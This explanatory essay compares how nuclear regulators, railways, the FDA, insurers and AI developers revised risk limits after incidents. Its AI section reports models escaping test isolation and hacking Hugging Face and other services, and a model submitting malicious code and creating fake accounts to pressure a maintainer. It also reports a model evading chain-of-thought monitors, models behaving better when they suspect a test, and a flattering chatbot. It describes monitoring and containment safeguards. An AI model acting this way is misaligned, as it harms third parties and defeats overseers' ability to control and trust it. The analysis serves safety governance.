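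In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission and an inquiry by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) recommended that the NRC explain its safety philosophy better. The NRC's advisory committee drafted numerical goals in 1980. The agency then held two workshops, invited public comment and tried out a revised version for two years before adopting the final policy in 1986.

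Under the policy, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 percent to the risk of accidental death for an average person within a mile of a plant. The plant's operation should add no more than 0.1 percent to the risk of death from cancer for people within 10 miles. The trial version used 50 miles, and some later summaries still give that distance. The limits below are calculated from the round figures that the industry now uses.

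- Accidents: 5 in 10,000 per year × 0.001 = 1 in 2 million per year.
- Cancer: 2 in 1,000 per year × 0.001 = 1 in 500,000 per year.

Three Mile Island led the NRC to state a tolerance for risk that it had previously left unstated. The agency chose 0.1 percent because people near a plant "would have no special concern" about living there. The goals had little immediate effect on plants. They generally agreed with a few past decisions that the NRC checked, and by 1990 a sample of plants had done better than both goals required.

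The 1986 policy also suggested that a "large release" of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million reactor-years. NRC staff spent years trying to define "large release" and gave up in 1993, after finding that any definition would make this guideline far stricter than the health goals it was supposed to support. An organization that sets several limits for the same danger should check that they are consistent before publishing them.

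Japan was slower to settle on an acceptable level of risk. Its Nuclear Safety Commission published draft goals in 2003, including a yearly risk of death of about 1 in a million for people near a plant, but *Development and application of nuclear safety goals in Japan* describes the goals' regulatory status as ambiguous. In 2006, the commission added yearly targets of about 1 in 10,000 for damage to a reactor's core and 1 in 100,000 for failure of the containment around it. A paper for the Japan Atomic Energy Commission explains that the draft goals left out land contamination because the harm was hard to quantify and debate about a suitable level had made little progress.

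In March 2011, a tsunami cut off power and cooling at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. Zheng, Narukawa and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Proposed Hierarchical Safety Goal Framework for Japan* that radiation did limited direct damage to health, but contamination and the long relocation of residents were devastating. A limit only on deaths from radiation would therefore not have covered most of the harm.

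Japan's new regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority, responded by widening the scope of its limits. It decided that, excluding terrorism, accidents releasing more than 100 terabecquerels of cesium-137, a long-lived radioactive substance, should happen no more than about once in a million reactor-years. Ibaraki Prefecture's *新規制基準の背景・考え方* (2025), a summary of the reasoning behind the new rules, explains that a smaller release is unlikely to force nearby residents to evacuate for a long time. The Fukushima accident released about 10,000 terabecquerels, 100 times the threshold.

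The Nuclear Regulation Authority also changed how operators estimate danger. Rules that took effect in July 2013 require them to plan for a tsunami higher than the largest on record, according to the regulator's annual report. The new rules apply to existing plants. The earlier rules did not cover severe accidents, and the government had no legal means of applying new requirements to old reactors (Nuclear Regulation Authority, 2013).

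The accident alone was fairly weak evidence against the 2006 target for core damage. Japan had accumulated roughly 1,500 reactor-years by 2011. If each reactor had exactly a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of core damage and the reactors were independent, the chance of at least one such accident in that time would have been about 14 percent. The way it happened was much stronger evidence, because one wave disabled several reactors at once. Zheng and colleagues add that Japan had opportunities to build tsunami defenses in 2008, but that the work was postponed.

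The NRC considered the same accident but kept the scope of its safety goals, which have not changed since 1986. Its staff offered the option of exploring a separate goal for property damage, and most of its advisory committee supported doing so. In 2013, the commissioners chose only to update their cost-benefit guidance, reasoning that economic losses should not have the same regulatory standing as public health.

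Japan's release limit is still provisional. Fuketa (2025), in *安全目標を巡る議論について*, a set of slides by a former chairman of the Nuclear Regulation Authority, traces the latest review of the country's safety goals to 2020. Choosing a target is now difficult because operators report core damage risks between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 per year. Zheng and colleagues argue that the usual international target of 1 in 10,000 would encourage complacency, because every plant already meets it easily. They also warn that a strict target of 1 in a million could tempt operators to adjust their calculations until they pass.

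### Train protection in Britain

Automatic train protection monitors a train's speed and applies the brakes if the driver is about to pass a red signal. An inquiry into the 1988 crash at Clapham Junction in London recommended it for the whole network, and British Rail agreed to install it. In 1994, British Rail and its successor Railtrack estimated that this would cost about £14 million for each death prevented. The following year, the government accepted that a national system was not reasonably practicable. In 2001, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) was valuing each death prevented at about £1 million, so the cost was too high even by a test that favors safety.

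In September 1997, a train passed a red signal at Southall, in west London, and the crash killed seven people. The train had an automatic protection system, fitted under a pilot scheme, but the system was switched off. Two years later, another train passed a red signal at nearby Ladbroke Grove. That train had no such system, and 31 people died.

In August 1999, two months before the Ladbroke Grove crash, the government made regulations that led the railways to install a cheaper device, the Train Protection and Warning System, by the start of 2004. It stops trains at selected signals but may not stop the fastest trains in time. In 2001, a joint inquiry led by John Uff and Lord Cullen recommended full protection on high-speed lines, even though the cost per life saved was far above the normal level. The railways have still not installed full protection across the network.

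Even if the two crashes had convinced analysts that the full system would prevent twice as many deaths, each death prevented would still have cost £7 million. A revised estimate alone therefore could not have reversed the government's 1995 decision. The inquiry was in effect recommending that Britain pay more to prevent a death in a train crash than to prevent one elsewhere, which amounts to a lower tolerance for that kind of death. HSE's published limits on individual risk did not change.

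Southall also shows that revising a limit is not always enough. The train already had a better safeguard than the rules required, but it was switched off, so no change to the official limit would have helped.

### Power morcellators

A power morcellator cuts tissue into small pieces so that a surgeon can remove it through a tiny incision. Surgeons widely used morcellators to remove fibroids, benign growths in the uterus. But a growth that looks like a fibroid is occasionally a cancer, and cutting it up can spread the cancer through the abdomen. Surgeons often told patients that the chance of a hidden cancer was around 1 in 10,000.

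Amy Reed, a doctor in Boston, had the operation in 2013 and then learned that she'd had a hidden sarcoma, a type of cancer. She and her husband campaigned against the device. In April 2014, the FDA reviewed the published studies and estimated that about 1 in 350 women who have surgery for fibroids has a hidden sarcoma.

- At 1 in 10,000: 10 hidden cancers in 100,000 operations.
- At 1 in 350: about 286 hidden cancers in 100,000 operations.

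The FDA immediately discouraged the use of morcellators. In November 2014, it called for a prominent warning on their labels and advised against using them on most women with fibroids, including those near or past menopause. The largest manufacturer had already withdrawn its morcellators.

The change was mainly a new estimate of the risk. The FDA never published a rate of hidden cancer that it would accept, so nobody can say whether its tolerance changed as well. The estimate was also disputed. In 2014 the FDA put the risk of leiomyosarcoma, the most dangerous of these cancers, at about 1 in 500, while a federal review in 2017 put it between 1 in 770 and less than 1 in 10,000. The estimates differ partly because the cancer is so rare that the result depends heavily on which studies the reviewers include.

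The restriction also had a downside, because some women had open surgery instead. Researchers led by John Harris found that in Michigan hospitals, the rate of major complications from hysterectomy (removal of the uterus) rose from 2.2 to 2.8 percent after the FDA's first warning. That is 600 more complications per 100,000 operations, which the FDA had to weigh against a much smaller number of spread cancers, which are usually much more serious. In 2020, it recommended that surgeons use morcellators only on suitable patients and only inside a bag that contains the tissue.

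The FDA's *Factors to Consider Regarding Benefit-Risk in Medical Device Product Availability* (2016) states that a conclusion about a device may change as doctors gain experience or new treatments appear. Officials may compare current evidence with the assessment made before the device went on sale, which is much easier if that assessment included a number.

### Hurricane Andrew

Before 1992, most insurers set hurricane premiums from their own past losses. This works well for frequent events such as car accidents but poorly for rare ones such as severe storms. A storm that causes $1 billion in losses and strikes once every 50 years on average has an expected cost of $20 million a year. An insurer with 20 years of records has about a 67 percent chance (0.98²⁰) of never having seen such a storm, and would then estimate its cost at zero.

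A 1986 industry study examined how insurers would cope with two hurricanes that cost $7 billion each. In August 1992, Hurricane Andrew struck south of Miami and caused about $15.5 billion in insured losses, and several insurers failed. Within hours of the storm's arrival, Karen Clark's company AIR had used a catastrophe model to warn clients that losses could exceed $13 billion, but many underwriters refused to believe the figure.

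A catastrophe model simulates thousands of years of possible storms. For each storm, it estimates the wind speed at every insured building, the damage to a building of that type, and the resulting claims. Insurers adopted these models quickly after Hurricane Andrew, and Florida set up a commission in 1995 to review the models.

An insurer may have to cover fewer houses when its estimate of storm losses rises, even if its tolerance for its own failure stays the same. Suppose an insurer has $500 million to pay claims and wants to survive a once-in-a-century storm. It can insure 25,000 houses if it expects such a storm to cost $20,000 per house, but only 10,000 if a model raises that estimate to $50,000. After Hurricane Andrew, insurers cut back on coastal policies and made homeowners pay a larger share of hurricane damage, and Florida created a public fund to share the largest losses.

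Modelers can also overreact. After the destructive hurricane seasons of 2004 and 2005, the modeling company RMS raised its estimate of expected losses in Florida and the Gulf Coast by about 40 percent, partly because experts forecast more frequent storms. No major hurricane then struck the American mainland until 2017. The quiet years may have been luck, but they are a reason to be wary of estimates revised soon after a disaster.

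### NotPetya

In June 2017, malicious software called NotPetya spread from a Ukrainian accounting program to companies around the world. The White House put the damage at about $10 billion. The United States and Britain blamed the Russian military.

Many NotPetya victims had property insurance that covered damage to data but excluded acts of war. Several insurers refused to pay, arguing that the attack was an act of war. In Merck's case, the New Jersey courts decided that the exclusion didn't apply because its wording concerned traditional military action. Merck settled with its remaining insurers in January 2024.

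Insurers responded by changing what their policies exclude. In 2022, Lloyd's of London, the specialist insurance market, told its insurers that new cyber policies would have to exclude state-backed attacks that significantly impair a country's ability to function or defend itself. The requirement took effect in March 2023. Lloyd's reasoned that losses from such attacks could be far larger than the market could pay.

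Lloyd's narrowed the range of harms it counted, whereas Japan had widened its range after Fukushima. Narrowing the range is a reasonable way for an insurer to stay solvent, but it doesn't reduce the danger to everyone else, and insured companies now bear more of the risk. The new wording may also lead to new disputes, because someone has to establish who launched an attack. The American government took about eight months to publicly blame Russia for NotPetya.

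### Evidence or alarm?

Defenders of these revisions can point out that one accident sometimes justifies a very large change in an estimate. Suppose the owner of the chemical plant was 99 percent sure of its analysis, which put the yearly chance of a fatal leak at 1 in 50,000. If the analysis was flawed, the chance was 1 in 500.

- Risk before the leak: 0.99 × 1/50,000 + 0.01 × 1/500 ≈ 1 in 25,000.
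- Chance that the analysis was flawed, given a leak in the first year: about 50%.
- Risk after the leak: 0.5 × 1/50,000 + 0.5 × 1/500 ≈ 1 in 1,000.

A single leak makes the estimated risk about 25 times higher, so the plant now fails its limit of 1 in 10,000. The estimate rises this much because a leak is much more likely at a plant with a flawed analysis than at one with a sound analysis.

Skeptics can reply that publicity mattered more than new facts, because much of the evidence was available before the incidents. In 1980 the NRC's advisers discussed the loss of farmland and water supplies, and at about the same time the company General Atomic proposed a limit on property damage. NRC staff pointed out in 1997 that Chernobyl had shown how serious contaminated land could be. The Clapham Junction inquiry had recommended automatic train protection eight years before the Southall crash. In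 2006 a pathologist in Pennsylvania had warned the largest maker of morcellators about hidden cancers. AIR had been modeling hurricanes since 1987, and Britain's insurance regulator had raised the problem of unpriced cyber cover in 2016.

Evidence seems to explain the direction of most of these changes, and alarm much of their timing. The estimates for hurricanes and hidden cancers rose because little evidence supported the old ones. The case for alarm as the cause is strongest for the railways, where the Uff and Cullen inquiry recommended a system that cost far more per life saved than other safety measures.

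The railway recommendation can still be right, because a tolerance depends on what people are willing to accept, and an accident can teach them that they care more about a harm than they had realized. Scope also depends on what people are willing to accept, so Japan and the United States could study the same accident and reach different conclusions. Public feeling is a much worse guide to probabilities, and people tend to overlook the harm a new restriction causes, such as complications from open surgery.

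Political pressure can also lead a regulator to revise its rules when there has been no accident. In 2025, an executive order criticized the scientific model behind American radiation rules. *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the NRC's proposed revision keeps that model but removes the requirement to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable". The NRC (2026) says the proposal "Reaffirms Current Safety Standards". But if operators no longer have to reduce doses below the limit wherever they reasonably can, the agency is accepting more risk in practice, even though neither the limit nor the risk estimate has changed.

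### The steps of a sound revision

1. Investigate before changing the number. The organization should find out whether the incident was bad luck, a flaw in the analysis or a safeguard that nobody had switched on. It can impose temporary restrictions in the meantime, as the FDA did with morcellators. The investigators should not be the people who made the original estimate.

2. Update the estimate while holding the tolerance fixed. This shows whether the activity still meets the old limit. The organization should publish the old and new estimates in the same units, with a range for each, and check whether the same flaw affects its other estimates.

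3. Restate the level, including the harms it covers. Even if the tolerance stays the same, the organization should confirm that it considered a change. If it adds a harm, it needs a measurable limit for it, such as Japan's 100 terabecquerels. It should also estimate what the new limit will cost and which other risks may rise as a result.

4. Record the reason, and specify whether the estimate, the tolerance or the scope changed. The record should include the arguments that lost. The NRC's history preserves the disagreement among its advisers over property damage, so a future commission can reopen the question without starting again.

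5. Set a review date. The NRC gave its 1983 goals a two-year trial and revised them at the end of it. In 2001, it put off a further revision until it had made more progress on related work, without fixing a date, and the policy still hasn't changed. Zheng and colleagues propose that Japanese operators reset their targets at a safety review every ten years, each time below their current estimate of risk. Ten years may suit a reactor that runs for decades, but a product that changes every few months needs a much earlier date.

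## How AI developers have revised their limits

AI developers change their rules far more often than nuclear regulators do. Between April 2025 and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic made at least eight significant changes to how they limit the risks of their most capable models. Half of these added safeguards. None included a maximum probability of harm, so outsiders usually can't tell whether a company now accepts more risk or less.

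| Date | Revision | Main prompt | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI rewrites its Preparedness Framework | Competition and better testing | Wording and scope |
| May 2025 | OpenAI adds launch criteria | Incident | Scope |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its unilateral promise to pause | Competition and measurement trouble | Consequence of exceeding the limit |
| August 2026 | OpenAI pauses some training | Incident and a test result | Safeguards |
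| August 2026 | Anthropic pauses some training | Incidents | Safeguards |
| September 2026 | OpenAI pauses again and moves toward safety cases | Incident | Safeguards and standard of evidence |
| November 2026 | Anthropic counts a threshold as met | Measurement trouble | Estimate |
| November 2026 | Anthropic delays training | No specific incident | Safeguards, and perhaps the tolerance |

### OpenAI's July incident and the August pause

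In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well its models could hack, and reduced their safeguards to measure their full ability. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how the models got past the controls that isolated them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face's. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. They also hacked four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

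The incident exposed a gap in OpenAI's limits. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards before the release of a model that reaches the "High" threshold, but it requires them during development only if the model reaches "Critical". In July, OpenAI had never rated a model Critical, so the framework didn't require development safeguards for the models that broke into Hugging Face, which caused damage without being released. OpenAI later concluded from retrospective tests that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident, but the models involved were in its laboratory.

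OpenAI responded with a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards. It held back its largest planned run until August 28. OpenAI had announced the pause on August 7 in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It also paused because its next model, Astra, did well enough in early tests that the company could not rule out a Critical rating.

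OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the new safeguards. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, but extended it to all reinforcement learning and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, use tools. The system is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If the alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI also redesigned its networks so that one breach should not be enough to reach the internet.

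The monitoring uses computing power equal to roughly 20 percent of the amount it monitors. This roughly indicates how much OpenAI will spend on safety, but an ALARP inspector would also ask how much harm the monitoring prevents. OpenAI wrote that the risks of internal development grow as models become more capable. In effect, this raised its estimate of the risk, but it gave no figure for that estimate or for the risk it would accept.

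### Astra's Critical rating

On September 1, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, and it released the model two days later. The threshold's wording had not changed since August 7, when OpenAI was still unsure of Astra's rating. A model can meet the threshold by finding and exploiting unknown flaws without human help, or by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

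The release therefore depended on the second half of the rule, which requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI supported its judgment with test results.

- When testers used techniques meant to defeat its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59 percent for Sol. The share that got past the model's own refusals fell from 41 to 8.5 percent.
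- In tests modeled on the July incident, Sol tried to break into surrounding systems 56 percent of the time when it ran without the safeguards on OpenAI's public products. Astra never did.

These are large improvements, but neither result is a probability of severe harm. The first doesn't include the additional filters around the model, or the number of criminals who will try. For the second, even 300 tests without such an attempt would leave an upper bound of about 1 percent on the rate, and only if the tests resembled real use.

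One safeguard had also become less reliable. OpenAI's monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in this reasoning, and could sometimes evade the monitors when testers instructed it to. OpenAI answers that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often overall. Both findings matter because monitoring is supposed to catch cases where training has failed. Without a stated risk tolerance, neither OpenAI nor its critics can show whether the better training outweighs the weaker monitoring.

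OpenAI's Preparedness Framework was once more specific about how much risk could remain. The first version, from December 2023, graded risk after safeguards as low, medium, high or critical, and allowed a release only at medium or below. The grades were words rather than numbers, but each had a description that an outsider could compare with the model. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced the grades with two capability thresholds and the "sufficiently minimize" test. The change made it clearer when OpenAI needs safeguards, but harder to judge whether they are good enough.

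At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees the decision. In August, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*), but both accounts agree that senior staff in different teams now handle different risks, such as those from biology and cyberattacks. Specialists may know their own subjects better, but someone still has to check that they are all accepting similar levels of risk.

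The stronger safeguards also have a downside for the public. OpenAI limited access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities and acknowledged that this would block some legitimate work by businesses and agencies repairing their own systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). A full account of the decision would have compared the attacks the limits would prevent with the repairs they would delay.

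### A second pause and the move to safety cases

OpenAI again paused training and testing of its most capable models, from September 20 to October 1, after an internal model got around security controls and gained unauthorized access to the internet (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*).

Two breakouts in one year are much stronger evidence than one. If OpenAI had expected its models to break out once every ten years, the chance of two or more breakouts in a year would have been only about 1 in 200. Either the company was very unlucky or breakouts were more likely than that. If OpenAI had published an estimate, outsiders could have seen how much the estimate changed after July and again after September.

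According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, the company now runs frontier training without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also has its strongest models continually test the barriers that contain them.

The more fundamental change is in the evidence expected of developers. On September 28, OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star", so it does not claim to have reached that standard. It now also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

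A capability threshold lets a company proceed until tests suggest that a model is dangerous, whereas a safety case requires it to argue first that the work is safe. That requirement would have been useful before the July test. But Feakins and colleagues describe a safety case as an argument that a system is "acceptably safe", and "acceptably" has to be defined. A British chemical plant can argue that it meets HSE's limits, but OpenAI has adopted safety cases without a numerical limit for them to meet.

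### The flattering model

OpenAI had already revised its launch rules after a less dramatic failure. In late April 2025, it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and encouraged their bad ideas. OpenAI withdrew it within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), the company said that its automated tests and a trial with users had gone well, but it had no launch test for flattery. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, and OpenAI released the update anyway.

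OpenAI then promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a model's launch, even if it couldn't measure them precisely and the other results looked good. This expanded the kinds of harm it covered, much as Japan did when it decided to limit land contamination after Fukushima. Unlike Japan, OpenAI set no measurable limit for the newly covered harms.

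The Preparedness Framework could not easily have covered the harm from a flattering chatbot. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had restricted the framework to risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. A flattering chatbot harms users gradually, one at a time, so it would probably not meet the last criterion. OpenAI had also moved persuasion out of the framework, to handle it through usage rules and investigations of misuse. Narrowing the framework made it easier to apply, but left slower harms to rules that get less attention until something goes wrong.

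### Anthropic's July incidents

Anthropic had a similar problem in July 2026. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise with internet access and with Anthropic's cyber safeguards turned off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported that no harm resulted.

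The institute later replayed the scenario to find out why this happened. Its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce the rate of attacks. When researchers asked the model about such an attack separately, it often answered that attacking would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less often but were more likely to say that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may disappear in real use.

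*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after this and another incident. Anthropic attributed the model's conduct partly to "motivated reasoning", because the model had kept treating its surroundings as a simulation after encountering evidence that they were real. The company built a system that blocks apparent attempts to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person. It also blocked most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. It had been moving about 150 product engineers to security work since April, so the incidents can't have prompted those transfers.

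All of these changes were to safeguards, and they suggest that both companies had underestimated the risk during testing. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* notes that Meta reported a similar incident, so developers should probably treat escapes from testing as an ordinary hazard.

### Rules that depend on competitors

Some revisions dealt with competition rather than accidents. OpenAI's April 2025 framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the overall danger had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and conclude that it did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

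These conditions are better than having none, but the third limits marginal risk, so OpenAI could meet it with much looser safeguards once a rival has released a dangerous model. The clause lets the company accept more total risk without changing any threshold.

Anthropic went further in February 2026 when it dropped its unilateral commitment to pause. It gave three main reasons when it announced the new policy: tests could no longer show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had been slow to act, and a single company would find it very hard to provide the old policy's strongest safeguards without help. The last two reasons concern what one company can achieve while others continue developing AI.

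Suppose a company considers a 1 percent yearly chance of catastrophe acceptable, and its safeguards leave a 2 percent chance. A policy like Anthropic's original one would require the company to stop, but a policy like the present one would let it continue if its rivals were continuing too, as long as it explained its decision. The company could still call 1 percent the right limit for the industry while accepting 2 percent itself. Of the eight revisions, this one most clearly raised the risk that a company might knowingly accept.

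Anthropic can reply that a promise it would have had to break was worth little, and that the world might have been in more danger if the company had stopped developing frontier AI. That may be true, but it is an argument for accepting more risk, and Anthropic should present it as one.

### A threshold met on a forecast

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic told investors that, based on a forecast, it had met its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Five days earlier, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had published its own assessment. With access to internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the increase probably came from AI's help with the research. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the normal rate, so METR's estimate suggests that the company may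 already have reached it based on observed progress. The comparison isn't exact, because much of AI research isn't well specified and METR and Anthropic may define the normal rate differently.

METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that it understated the acceleration. Outsiders can't easily judge the dispute because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

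Anthropic deserves credit for acting on a forecast, which is more cautious than waiting for proof. But this approach also leaves it largely to the company to judge when the limit has been crossed. If progress had already doubled by August, its risk report gave readers false reassurance for about three months. In November the estimate changed, but the limit stayed at a doubling. Anthropic had earlier reworded the limit more than once, which makes it hard to compare this year's assessment with last year's.

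### A delay without an incident

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the first stage of training for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Amodei denied any link to a specific incident and said the aim was a "higher standard of safety". Anthropic is using the time to improve its models' alignment and their protection against theft. It is also moving more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to projects such as alignment.

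"Higher standard" suggests a lower tolerance for risk. But *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), written two months earlier, began its argument for slowing down with how fast AI had advanced since the summer, which is a reason to raise the estimate of risk. The company could have lowered its tolerance, raised its estimate, or done both, and any of these changes would have delayed training.

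Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make later models more capable. If a company trained such a model every three months and started on the next only after the wait, each cycle would be about 15 percent longer. It is easy to check whether a developer has waited 14 days, but the wait limits speed, and nobody has published an estimate of how much it reduces risk.

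Amodei rejects the idea that AI developers are rolling dice with "some fixed, random probability of disaster", because the size of the risk depends on what they do. That is correct, and the same is true of airplanes. An airplane maker can change the probability of a crash by redesigning a part, and the FAA's limit determines when the design is good enough. A limit is useful precisely when the risk depends on the developer's choices.

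The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts more than he argues that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. A published estimate, with its assumptions, would at least give the two something specific to disagree about.

### Must early rules be adjustable?

Developers defend frequent revision by arguing that nobody knew enough at the start to write good rules. OpenAI calls its framework a "living document" and wants governments to set rules now and strengthen them as they learn. It also reviews its Frontier Governance Framework at least once every 12 months, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. The events of 2026 support this defense for safeguards, because a company that had frozen its monitoring rules in 2025 would have been slower to extend monitoring to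 the internal tests that went wrong.

Critics charge that limits loosen as models approach them, so they constrain a company only while following them requires no sacrifice. This seems right about some promises to stop. Anthropic made its promise to pause when the need seemed distant, and withdrew it after it had become hard to show that its models were within its limits. OpenAI's clause about rivals could similarly loosen its limits. But OpenAI's cyber threshold is a clear exception, because the company did not change it when Astra reached it. Both companies also held back valuable training runs.

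Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the world needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than case-by-case decisions. Many people inside the companies seem to agree. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed a letter asking the American government to help build a way to slow frontier development if necessary. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

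The companies' motives are also in question. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and experts told the Associated Press that the companies appeared to be trying to set the terms of their own safety rules, as ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) reported. A pause can still reduce risk even if it is also good publicity. The access companies give outsiders is a better test of their sincerity than the tone of their statements, and their record on access is mixed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee level" access, but the pilot program appeared much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

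A company could tighten a limit immediately but loosen one only after a long notice period or with the approval of someone outside the company. This would keep most of the flexibility and answer much of the criticism. A developer that found its limit inconvenient the week before a launch would then have to delay the launch.

### What incident reports could add

So far, developers have mostly decided for themselves what to disclose about their incidents. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required them to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. From 2027, California will publish an anonymized yearly summary. Starting January 1, 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours.

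These reports could improve later revisions by pooling evidence. No developer has many escapes of its own to learn from, but a regulator that receives reports from all of them could notice a recurring weakness. It could then ask every company to raise its estimate, including those that have been lucky. A company that proposed to loosen a limit would also have to explain any reports that suggested it shouldn't.

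The legal definitions may leave out the most useful cases. In California, a loss of control or the theft of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can count without an injury, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so a developer in OpenAI's position might argue that it had no duty to report it. Aviation regulators learn a great deal from near misses, and AI regulators would need to collect them too.

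Regulators would also need to know how much testing each developer does. Suppose developers have 6 escapes in 1,000 high-risk tests one year and 12 in 3,000 the next. The number of escapes has doubled, but the rate has fallen from 0.6 to 0.4 percent. A regulator that sees only the number of escapes will conclude that containment is getting worse, and may tighten the wrong rule. If developers also had to state the escape rate they had expected before each incident, the regulator could tell whether the estimate was wrong or the company had knowingly accepted the risk.
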